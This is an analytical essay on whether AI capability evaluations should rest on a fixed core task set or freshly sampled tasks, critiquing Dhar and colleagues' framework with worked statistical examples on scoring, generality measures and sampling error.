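# Fixed or changing tasks: whether AI capability evaluation should rest on a permanent core task set

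## What is a core task set, and what is the alternative?

A capability evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do by giving it problems and scoring its answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use the results to show that a new method improves on an old one, and how regulators use them as evidence about risk. Each evaluation requires someone to choose the problems.

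A core task set is a list of tasks that evaluators decide matter, fix in advance, and use to measure every model, current and future. They treat these tasks as representing a model's capability in general. The alternative is to choose new tasks for each evaluation, as a sample of whatever people want models to do at the time. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues for the alternative, and its notation is precise enough to express the disagreement.

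### From items to a score

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the item, a single question or problem with a rule for scoring the answer. A task is a kind of work, and one or more items represent it. For example, *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) uses the simple task of counting how often a word occurs in a list. An item is one particular list, say of 20 entries, each either "mango" or "peach". There are 2<sup>20</sup> such lists, a little over a million, so even this simple version of the task has far more items than an evaluator would want to run. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes instead. Each maze is an item with its own width, height, walls and goal, and the evaluator also has to decide how often different mazes should appear, for instance by including only solvable ones within a certain range of sizes.

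Terminology varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for outside testers. *Best Practice* (2026) uses "test item" for a single question and "evaluation" for a set of tasks, and adds in a footnote that others call this set a benchmark. "Benchmark" is the more common word for a collection of items with a scoring procedure. A suite is several benchmarks that an evaluator runs and reports together.

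The scoring rule can be as simple as one point for a right answer, but long answers take more work to score. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses a benchmark of 615 questions, each with a list of equally weighted criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The score for a question is the share of criteria met, and the benchmark score is the unweighted mean across all questions. A stricter score counts only the questions on which the answer met every criterion. An answer that meets four of five criteria therefore earns 0.8 points under the ordinary rule and none under the strict one.

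Combining benchmarks into a suite requires one more decision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, made-up scores on three real benchmarks. The last two rows below are calculated from those scores.

| Benchmark | Items | Galleon | Dreadnought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| HumanEval (Python coding) | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% |
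| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Mean of the three benchmark scores | | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| All 7,664 items pooled | | 69.1% | 68.4% |

Dreadnought is ahead if each benchmark counts for a third. Galleon is ahead if each item counts the same, because MATH then carries 65% of the weight and HumanEval about 2%. Both calculations are correct, but they reflect different judgments about how much each kind of work matters. A suite's headline number always depends on such a judgment, whether or not its makers thought about it. The same is true of a single benchmark that covers many subjects. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, is practically a suite already. It has about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 test questions in each, according to Wolfe in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*.

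### The task distribution and two ways to average over it

Dhar and colleagues begin with the set of all tasks, $\mathcal{T}$, which may be infinite. On this set they place a probability measure $Q$, the task distribution, which describes the tasks one wants to know about and how much each counts. A model $M$'s performance on a task $t$, written $f_M(t)$, is between 0 and 1.

Hardly anyone had to think about $Q$ when evaluating a single-purpose system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *AI Model Evaluation* notes that earlier models had one specific task to be good at. For the chess computer Deep Blue, evaluators only had to choose the opponents. A general-purpose model accepts any request that a user can phrase, including combinations of tasks, such as Burden's example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. Nobody can therefore test every task, and different users would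 pick different ones.

Given $Q$, the first of the two quantities in dispute is the average of the model's performance over the whole distribution:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Dhar and colleagues call this the model's generality. In words: draw tasks at random according to their weights, and $E_G$ is how well the model does on average. Its rival uses only a subset $S$ of the tasks, which the evaluator has fixed beforehand:

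$$E_S(M) = F\big((f_M(t))_{t \in S}\big)$$

$F$ combines the separate results into one number, which Dhar and colleagues call stability. It can be a plain mean, a weighted mean or a stricter rule, and the evaluator has to choose it in advance too.

Miller's two models can show how the quantities differ. Suppose a firm wants a model for four kinds of work, and the suite's three benchmarks measure three of them exactly. No benchmark measures the fourth, answering customers' e-mails. The models, the figures for the e-mail work and the firm's weights are all fictional.

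| Task | Galleon | Dreadnought | Share of the firm's work now | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 65.5% | 63.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Python coding | 83.6% | 86.7% | 20% | 70% |
| School mathematics in many languages | 75.3% | 78.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Customers' e-mails | 80% | 70% | 60% | 10% |

Let $S$ be the three tasks in the suite and $F$ the plain mean. $E_S$ is then 74.8% for Galleon and 75.9% for Dreadnought in both years. With the firm's own weights as $Q$, $E_G$ is now 78.8% for Galleon and 73.4% for Dreadnought. A year later, when most of the work is coding, Dreadnought leads by 81.8% to 80.6%, although neither model has changed. With some other figures for the e-mails, the same model would have led on both averages in both years, so the example only illustrates the symbols and doesn't show how often the two averages disagree in practice.

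The change at the firm between the two years is a distribution shift, which means that the tasks or their weights differ between the evaluation and the situation one cares about. $Q$ can also gain tasks that did not exist when the evaluator chose $S$. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives an example of a shift that doesn't depend on time passing. A model that scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks may do worse in a clinic, where the questions are noisier and the information is ambiguous.

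Dhar and colleagues use "stability" for the assumption that one fixed set of tasks stays representative of what matters, and for the score that rests on that assumption. The word could be mistaken for repeatability, which means that a second run gives the same number as the first. A benchmark can have perfectly repeatable scores even if the assumption is completely false. The Stanford chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run, but whose items came from a tutorial site that the top-scoring models had in their training data. Those scores measure memory of particular solutions. "Fixed-set score" is a safer name for performance on exactly the tasks in $S$, with no claim about any others.

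### What one number can mean

Nobody can compute $E_G$ directly, because that would require running every task in $Q$. An evaluator can only estimate it from the tasks tested, and the result is a generalised score: estimated performance over the distribution from which those tasks came. A fixed-set score and a generalised score often look the same when reported. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the given set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

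The difference appears in the uncertainty. Dreadnought beats Galleon on HumanEval by 3.1 points. Leaving aside any randomness in the models' answers, that lead is certain for the benchmark's 164 questions. Miller proposes treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The 95% confidence interval for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's then runs from −7.2 to +1.0 points. Because the interval includes zero, Dreadnought's lead may be due to which 164 questions the benchmark happens to contain. The same thing occurs with real models. NIST tested 22 of them on three benchmarks, and its announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* calls overlooking this distinction the fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter commits it by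 measuring a success rate on one kind of list and reporting it as the rate at which the model can count.

A generalised score applies only to the pool of tasks from which its sample was drawn. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, explicitly treats its 1,000 tasks as a sample from a hypothetical larger population of language-education tasks, and its error bars account for that sampling. They do not cover tasks in tax law, just as Miller's interval for HumanEval does not cover the customers' e-mails. The Stanford chapter distinguishes two inferences from a result such as 430 correct answers out of 500. The first is from the 500 questions to more questions of the same kind, and a larger sample makes it safer. The second is to differently worded questions, other formats and the conditions of actual use, and adding more questions of the same kind does not help with it. In Dhar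 and colleagues' notation, $Q$ is a distribution over tasks, so estimating $E_G$ requires a sample of tasks as well as a sample of items within each task.

### Shared, unchanging and defining tasks

People who call for testing models "on the same tasks" may mean different things. The most modest demand is for shared tasks, meaning that every model in a comparison on a given date takes the same ones. Miller's question-by-question comparison of Galleon and Dreadnought requires only this, so the evaluator could discard the questions afterward.

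Unchanging tasks let evaluators compare a score from 2026 with one from 2023. The International Network's guide recommends test procedures that allow comparison "across models, versions, or time points". Giving every model the same tasks allows comparison across models, but not across time points unless the tasks also stay the same over time. An evaluator can keep the counting task for a decade but change its items, by generating new lists of mangoes and peaches for every test, or can keep the items too, by reusing the same lists. Both count as a fixed set $S$ in the notation above, which concerns tasks.

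Defining tasks are those an evaluator declares to stand for capability itself, so that a model counts as capable if it does well on them. This is a much larger claim than the other two, and an evaluator can keep tasks for years without making it. For example, someone who thinks MMLU's choice of 57 subjects is arbitrary could still use them to plot a trend line.

In this dispute, a core task set is an unchanging set of tasks that defines the capability being evaluated. Dhar and colleagues ask instead for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the evaluation, and reject the idea that evaluators must name a canonical set of "core" challenges in advance. Under this alternative, an evaluator can still draw one sample and give it to every model in that evaluation.

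### What the score is for

Carro and colleagues list several purposes for evaluations, including comparing systems on a large scale, tracking progress and providing assurance that a system is safe. These purposes place different demands on the tasks. Someone choosing between two models this month needs a ranking. Someone plotting how fast AI improves needs scores from different dates on a common scale. Unchanging tasks provide this directly, and statisticians can sometimes also provide it by linking, which means placing scores from two different task sets on one scale. A safety team that wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold, for instance in its usefulness for cyberattacks, may test that model alone.

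Suppose the makers of a benchmark replace its items with harder ones, and every model's score drops by ten points. On MGSM, Galleon falls from 75.3% to 65.3% and Dreadnought from 78.0% to 68.0%. The ranking stays the same, but a chart of progress now shows a decline in ability that didn't happen, unless someone corrects for the new items. And if a company had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70%, the promise would no longer cover either model, though both are as capable as before.

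Keeping the same items would have avoided this, but it would not have shown that 70% was a sensible threshold. Burden gives the example of two systems that score 80% and 50%. The first is probably better, but if the items were trivially easy, neither system is much good, and if they were very hard, both may be impressive. For this reason, the International Network's guide advises evaluators to look for a validated baseline, such as human performance on the same items. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

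## Does the argument against a canonical core task set hold up?

Dhar and colleagues argue against core task sets as part of a broader case that researchers should stop testing language models for intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind such tests. The first, generality, is that developers should build systems that handle many kinds of task. The second, stability, is that one fixed set of tasks, often reasoning or planning problems, stays representative. The third, realism, is that intelligence is a real property of the system and explains why it succeeds.

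Dhar and colleagues argue that the assumption of stability follows from realism. If intelligence is real and unchanging, the abilities that come with it are unchanging too, so an evaluator can list them once and build a permanent set of tasks. They keep generality but reject realism and stability. They point out that neither neuroscience nor cognitive science has an agreed definition of intelligence, and that a system can succeed at many tasks because the tasks overlap in what they demand. If no single capacity explains those successes, there is no reason to expect one list of tasks to represent intelligence.

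People can also want fixed tasks for other reasons, such as plotting progress over the years, which doesn't depend on whether intelligence exists. The argument from realism therefore counts only against tasks that evaluators treat as defining capability. Dhar and colleagues need a further argument against unchanging tasks in general, and the closest they come to one is a thought experiment about robots.

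### Three engineers and three sports

Three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer optimises average performance over all three sports, and his robot learns skills that carry over from one to another. The stability engineer assumes he knows the relevant tasks in advance and optimises only for handball and badminton. His robot excels at both but fails at polo.

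The realism engineer believes in a general "athletic intelligence". He supposes that a list of $k$ numbers, $I(M)$, describes robot $M$, and that for each task $t$ a function $g_t$ turns this list into a score. The robot's overall performance is then

$$E_R(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[g_t(I(M))]$$

Dhar and colleagues say he also fails, because the three sports place incompatible demands on the design and no finite list of numbers can capture them all.

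They conclude that an evaluator can pursue generality without the other two assumptions, and needs only a diverse and representative sample of tasks "at evaluation time". The evaluator can then add new tasks as they emerge, whereas a static benchmark loses relevance once models reach the top of its scale or learn tricks that work only on that test. They also present two theorems about the benefit of testing on several tasks.

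Dhar and colleagues also offer some evidence from real models. One chart compares scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out an abstract rule from a few examples, with scores on LMArena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Another shows scores on OpenBookQA (science questions), an entity-extraction test (finding names and similar items in a text) and StackUnseen (programming questions). A model that does better on ARC-AGI doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena or on the practical tasks. Dhar and colleagues call the correlation limited, though they give no coefficient in the text.

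The charts give a fair reason not to use ARC-AGI as a stand-in for everything people want from a model, but they are much weaker evidence about fixed task sets. OpenBookQA is itself a fixed set, and the charts don't show how well a broad fixed suite would have tracked the practical work. Votes on LMArena can also reflect tone and layout, so some mismatch with ARC-AGI scores would be likely even if those scores measured ability perfectly.

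### Two earlier versions of the argument

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares "general" benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

The argument's two main cases are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. Two of the chosen tasks cover single sentences, two cover similarity and paraphrase, and four cover inference. In 2011, 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China. Neither collection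 is based on a theory of language or vision, yet researchers treated high scores on them as progress toward general ability in both.

Dhar and colleagues could accept all of this, but Raji and colleagues propose a different remedy. They say that adding more tasks won't make a benchmark a measure of general capability. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods such as audits and error analysis for broader questions. By that standard, a diverse sample of tasks has the same flaw if its makers present it as a measure of general capability, however recently they drew it. A well-scoped task can stay fixed, because Raji and colleagues object to the claim of generality. They compare today's general benchmarks unfavourably with the older speech-recognition and translation contests, in which teams competed on a shared dataset with a shared scoring rule.

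In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects instead that developers know the tasks in advance. He credits fixed test sets with being reproducible and fair, since everyone takes the same test, and with driving much of the progress in AI. He considers skill at chess exactly the right thing to measure for someone who wants only a chess computer, but he sees a problem when people treat the same kind of score as a sign of flexibility.

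Chollet argues that a developer who knows the task can "buy" a high score in two ways. One is to write his own understanding of the task into the program. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests, but Evans had done the thinking himself. The other is to supply more training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores a good action for each situation in a video game and, when a new situation comes up, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master the game and still be useless for anything else. OpenAI Five is a real example. It trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

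Chollet wants tasks that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Adding more tasks to the test doesn't satisfy him, because developers can practise for all of them. Nor do new items of a known task, because a fresh game level from a familiar level generator only tests whether a system can cope with more levels of the same kind. He designed ARC, the first version of ARC-AGI, to meet this requirement. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Dhar and colleagues object that a benchmark tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. They share Chollet's distrust of familiar tests but reject ARC, along with the idea that evaluators should measure intelligence at all.

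### Building for a test and measuring with it

The stability engineer's robot fails at polo because he built it for handball and badminton. But an evaluator can test the generality engineer's robot on only those two sports and get a correct fixed-set score for them, and the robot can still play polo afterward. Although $E_S$ is defined as a way of measuring, it is used as a design target in the thought experiment, and all of the brittleness comes from that change.

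The missing step is Chollet's argument that developers who find out which tasks the evaluators use may start building for those tasks. The choice of $S$ then does affect the models. Raji and colleagues give the example of chess, which in the 1960s led AI researchers to concentrate on deep searches through possible moves at the expense of other problems. We would need data, not a thought experiment, to find out how often this happens with current benchmarks and how much it distorts their scores.

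If the objection is that developers know the tasks in advance, the age of the tasks matters less than it seemed to. An evaluator could use the same tasks for years and keep them secret from developers by never publishing them, although every round of testing would risk a leak. An evaluator who chose new tasks every quarter but announced them three months ahead would give developers plenty of time to prepare. Choosing tasks "at evaluation time" helps only if developers can't find out or guess them in advance.

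The generality engineer also has a fixed list. Dhar and colleagues write his task environment as $Q = \{t_H, t_B, t_P\}$, which is handball, badminton and polo. His robot can play polo because polo was on the list. If the customer asks for a swimming robot next year, neither engineer will have designed one. A fair comparison would need a fourth sport that neither engineer knew about, and the thought experiment doesn't include one. If the stability engineer had fixed all three sports and averaged them with the same weights, $E_S$ and $E_G$ would be equal.

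The case against the realism engineer is also weaker than it looks. For three sports, a list of the robot's score in each sport is enough, with $g_t$ picking out the score for sport $t$. $E_R$ then exactly equals $E_G$. The incompatible demands of the three sports are just as much of a problem for the generality engineer, who also has to find a single design for all of them.

A more interesting form of realism would claim that one or two numbers predict results in many sports. Chollet, discussing physical fitness, expects people's results in sprinting, marathons, swimming and basketball throws to be correlated, so that a common factor would appear. But even a very fit person couldn't function on the surface of Venus. A common factor may therefore be real and useful within some range of tasks and predict nothing outside it. The robot example doesn't contain the data needed to determine whether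 language models have a common factor or how far it extends.

### Somebody has to choose Q

A sample of tasks can only be representative relative to a task distribution, here $Q$, and Dhar and colleagues don't say who should choose $Q$ or how. An evaluator can't avoid the choice by counting every possible task equally. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet cites, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem, so such an average couldn't separate a good system from a bad one. The evaluator has to leave some tasks out and weight the rest, which takes the same sort of judgment as choosing a core task set.

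Benchmark makers already make this judgment, usually without writing it down. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark questions as draws from a task space that the makers define only implicitly, and argue that nobody can treat a score as evidence of capability without a theory of what capability is. Most evaluations average over the questions, which assumes that every question is equally informative. $E_G$ is also an average, over tasks. Using it commits people to less than believing in intelligence does, but Dhar and colleagues overstate this when they present it as free of unresolved philosophical commitments.

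The idea of a hidden ability is useful in practice, although Dhar and colleagues write that bringing in intelligence yields no "operational gains". Item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, assumes a hidden ability. As Jo and Wilson explain, it allows testers to get good estimates from fewer questions, and many adaptive exams rely on it. This does not prove that intelligence is real, because the ability may only be skill at one kind of test.

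Stating $Q$ openly does have an advantage over naming core tasks, because the weights in a core task set are easy to overlook. The firm in the earlier example can write down that 60% of its work is customers' e-mails and 20% is coding. Its staff can then argue about those figures and revise them when the work changes.

But this advantage doesn't require new tasks for each evaluation. If the firm draws a random sample from $Q$ and keeps it, the sample will represent next year's work as well as this year's, provided the work stays the same and developers haven't trained on the sampled tasks. Random drawing justifies the inference from the sample to $Q$, so a hand-picked selection of current tasks may represent $Q$ less well, even if it is newer.

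### An average that Dhar and colleagues themselves reject

Dhar and colleagues define generality as the average $E_G$, then argue that no meaningful evaluation can depend on an average alone. Suppose two models each solve half of the tasks in $Q$, one the easier half and the other the harder half. Their averages are equal, but if the easier tasks come to make up 80% of the work, the first model will solve 80% of it and the second 20%. The argument is good, and it counts against $E_G$ as much as against the average on a fixed set.

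There are other reasons to be wary of averages over many tasks. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Raji and colleagues, observes that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while someone who plans to eat a mushroom may want at least 99%. Accuracy scores on the two tasks have the same range but mean different things, so their average is hard to interpret. Hernández-Orallo (2019) also notes in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that when researchers test on wider sets of tasks, it is unclear whether the best performers are the most general.

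To get beyond the average, Dhar and colleagues look at how success changes with difficulty. Each task has a difficulty $h(t)$, which rises with the resources needed to solve it. The curve

$$\psi_M(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q \mid h(t)=h}[f_M(t)]$$

gives model $M$'s average success on tasks of difficulty $h$. They calculate the average difficulty of the model's successes, $\bar{h}_M$, and then how widely the successes spread around it. Their measure of generality, $\Gamma_M$, is the reciprocal of the spread:

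$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}, \quad \text{where} \quad S_M^2 = \int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,(h - \bar{h}_M)^2\, dh$$

They interpret a small spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, which they regard as general behaviour.

The formula doesn't do what it was meant to do, as two imaginary models show. Novice solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it, and Expert solves every task up to difficulty 10. Novice's successes are centred on difficulty 1, and $S_M^2 = 2^3/12 \approx 0.67$, so its spread is 0.82 and its generality about 1.22. Expert's are centred on difficulty 5, and $S_M^2 = 10^3/12 \approx 83.3$, so its spread is 9.13 and its generality about 0.11. Expert can do everything Novice can and much more, but its generality is about one-eleventh of Novice's. Dividing $S_M^2$ by the area under the curve, which would turn the spread into an ordinary standard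 deviation, still ranks Novice higher, with a generality of 1.73 against 0.35 for Expert.

Dhar and colleagues say that they follow Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. The earlier measure is also the reciprocal of a spread, but the spread is a different quantity. It uses the area under the curve, $\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call capability, and the moment $m = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$:

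$$S^2 = 2m - \Psi^2$$

If a model solves every task up to difficulty $c$ and none beyond, then $\Psi = c$ and $m = c^2/2$, so the spread is zero for any $c$. Novice and Expert are both perfectly general, with infinite $\Gamma$, but they differ in capability, which is 2 for Novice and 10 for Expert.

Two more imaginary models make the contrast clearer. Scattered solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Specialist solves every task between difficulties 8 and 10 and fails all the easier ones.

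| Model | Capability $\Psi$ | Generality, formula of Dhar and colleagues | Generality, formula of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 1.22 | infinite |
| Expert | 10 | 0.11 | infinite |
| Scattered | 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Specialist | 2 | 1.22 | 0.18 |

The newer formula gives Specialist the same generality score as Novice, and gives Scattered a higher score than Expert. The original formula gives Specialist and Scattered far lower scores than Novice and Expert, the two models with a clean cut-off.

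Dhar and colleagues could probably fix this slip by going back to the original formula. But the original doesn't support their claim that fixing a subset of tasks removes the difficulty structure, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated their own measure on fixed sets. In one of their studies, 496 people took a test of 23 mazes with difficulties from 8.88 to 19.41. A fixed set has a usable difficulty curve as long as its items differ enough in difficulty.

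Dhar and colleagues also claim that their quantities remain stable under distribution shift. That is true if only the proportions of easy and hard tasks change, because $\psi_M$ averages separately at each level of difficulty, but it isn't true if the kind of work changes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an agent that fails every problem in one of four domains. If problems from that domain became more common at each difficulty, the agent's whole curve would drop.

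### What a fixed set cannot guarantee

Published replies to their argument are hard to find, but Dhar and colleagues answer three objections they expect: that developers already train models on many tasks, that a system that works well in its own domain doesn't need to be general, and that intelligence is real. They don't consider the objection that measuring progress over time requires an unchanging scale, which is the most practical reason for keeping tasks fixed.

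Their doubt about fixed sets nevertheless has a sound core, and it needs neither the robots nor the generality measure. Suppose that the tasks in $S$ make up a share $w$ of the total weight in $Q$, and that $a$ is the model's average on those tasks, using the weights from $Q$. On the remaining tasks its performance could be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

$$wa \;\le\; E_G(M) \;\le\; wa + (1-w)$$

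In the firm's case, the three benchmarks cover 40% of the work at first. Galleon averages 77.0% on that part, so its average over all the work could be anywhere from 30.8% to 90.8%. For Dreadnought the range is 31.4% to 91.4%. However precisely the firm measures the three tasks, it can't tell from those results alone which model to choose. A year later the same benchmarks cover 90% of the work. The ranges shrink to 72.6–82.6% for Galleon and 74.8–84.8% for Dreadnought, but they still overlap.

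A fresh sample has the same limit once the firm takes on a kind of work that wasn't in $Q$ at the time of sampling. In both years the uncertainty comes from the e-mails, so the firm can narrow the ranges only by testing the models on e-mails or finding evidence that models that do well on the three tasks also write good e-mails.

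## How much does a score on some tasks say about others?

The firm without an e-mail benchmark couldn't tell which model to choose, because a model's success on untested work could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Drawing the tested tasks at random from $Q$ removes part of this difficulty, because only chance then makes them easier or harder for the model than the rest, and statisticians can calculate how large that effect is likely to be.

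### Error from tasks and error from items

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ tasks from $Q$, then $m$ items from each, and averages the model's scores on all $nm$ items. This average is an estimate of $E_G$, and it can be wrong for two reasons. The model may happen to be unusually good or bad at the tasks in the draw, or the items within those tasks may be unusually easy or hard. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between tasks, meaning how much the model's true success rate $f_M(t)$ differs from one task to another, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of item scores within a task. Then

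$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{E}_G) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and $E_G$. Adding items of any kind reduces the $\sigma^2$ term, but only adding tasks reduces the $\tau^2$ term.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.30 between tasks and 0.40 within them. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with a model that gets half of all items right. The two variances, 0.09 and 0.16, add up to 0.25, the variance of that model's right-or-wrong scores.

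| Design | Total items | Variance from tasks | Variance from items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1,000 items | 1,000 | 0.09000 | 0.00016 | 0.300 |
| 20 tasks, 5 items each | 100 | 0.00450 | 0.00160 | 0.078 |
| 20 tasks, 50 items each | 1,000 | 0.00450 | 0.00016 | 0.068 |
| 100 tasks, 10 items each | 1,000 | 0.00090 | 0.00016 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 item each | 1,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00016 | 0.016 |

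With 20 tasks, cutting the total number of items from 1,000 to 100 adds only one percentage point to the standard error. Putting all 1,000 items into one task instead of 20 more than quadruples the standard error.

An evaluator with only one task also can't detect the problem, because scores from a single task contain no information about $\tau$. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the 1,000 scores by $\sqrt{1000}$, which gives an error of about 0.013, or 1.3 points, for an estimate that is typically 30 points off. With 20 tasks, the evaluator can average the model's scores on each task and divide the standard deviation of the 20 averages by $\sqrt{20}$. The result includes both sources of error.

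New tasks usually cost more than new items, so one item per task is rarely the best design. If setting up a task costs as much as running 100 items, the best number of items per task is $(\sigma/\tau)\sqrt{100}$, or about 13. The budget for 20 tasks of 50 items each would then cover 26 tasks of 13 items each, which would lower the standard error from 0.068 to 0.063. The gain is small, so evaluators don't need to find the exact balance as long as they avoid having very few tasks.

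### The missing term in two theorems

Theorem 1 of Dhar and colleagues is about the gap between a model's measured loss and its average loss over $Q$, and Theorem 2 is about the same gap for accuracy. In both, they claim that testing on $n$ tasks instead of one reduces the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, and both proofs end with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nm}$. For the example's 20 tasks of 50 items, that rate gives an error of $0.40/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.013. The correct figure is 0.068, about five times as large.

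The proof of Theorem 1 starts correctly. It bounds the error within each task by a term of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. For the error across tasks it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, and gets a term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their equation 12 adds the two terms. In simplified form it is

$$\text{largest gap} \;\lesssim\; \frac{a}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}$$

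The largest gap is the biggest difference, across all models in a given class, between a model's average loss over $Q$ and its average measured loss on the $n$ tasks. The factors $a$ and $b$ are larger if the class of models is richer or the bound is allowed a smaller chance of failing, and $a$ also rises very slowly with $n$. The appendix derives the same sum and adds that the error across tasks decreases as the number of tasks increases. But the final bound has only one term, of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$, and Dhar and colleagues don't justify the change. They make a related mistake with their bound for a single task, which they state as a limit on the error over all of $Q$ although it limits only the error on the task tested.

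A simple case shows that the final bound can't be right. If a model solves every item in half of the tasks in $Q$ and none in the other half, $E_G$ is 0.5. A test on one task gives a score of either 0 or 1, which is off by 0.5 even with a million items. With 20 tasks the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.11, no matter how many items each task has. The claimed rate would bring the error close to zero in both cases.

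The rate $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is correct only for a fixed-set score, which is the average on the $n$ tested tasks and does not extend to any others. Dhar and colleagues, who argue against fixed sets, are therefore wrong to attribute this precision to the generalised score.

Earlier learning theory distinguishes doing well on given tasks from doing well on new ones. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) finds that when a learner only needs to do well on $n$ given tasks, the number of examples needed per task falls at best in proportion to $1/n$. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which Dhar and colleagues cite as a source for their bounds, proves that the error on new tasks exceeds the measured error by at most $\varepsilon$, but the guarantee requires at least $64/\varepsilon^2$ tasks, however many examples each one provides. The corresponding bound in *The Benefit of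 Multitask Representation Learning* (2015) likewise contains a term that shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

These theorems are about training, so they are a poor guide to how many tasks an evaluator needs. For $\varepsilon = 0.10$, Baxter's condition requires at least 6,400 tasks, because his guarantee has to cover everything the learner might choose, whereas an evaluator has one finished model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the model's average true success rate on 185 random tasks will be within 0.10 of $E_G$ with 95% probability, whatever $Q$ is. If the standard deviation between tasks is 0.30, about 35 tasks are enough.

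The practical advice in the theorems still holds. If an evaluator replaces one task of $m$ items with $n$ tasks of $m$ items each, both parts of the variance fall by a factor of $n$, so the standard error falls by a factor of exactly $\sqrt{n}$. Even if the total number of items stays at 1,000, as in the table, 20 tasks give a much smaller standard error than one.

### Questions, repeated answers and the NIST report

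The same kind of calculation applies to questions within a benchmark, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller divides the variance of the average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from differences between runs on the same question. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

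Questions also often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculates a standard error of 0.44 points if the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages. The variance is about nine times larger, so nine DROP questions provide roughly as much information as one independent question. For MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, the standard error rises from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

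Keller and colleagues apply this kind of analysis in their NIST report, which separates benchmark accuracy (on the given questions) from generalised accuracy (on all similar questions). They tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual relative of MMLU).

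They compare three ways of calculating a score and its interval. The simplest averages all the questions and uses the ordinary standard error. The second, which they call regression-free, also uses averages but separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers. The third, a generalised linear mixed model, estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution.

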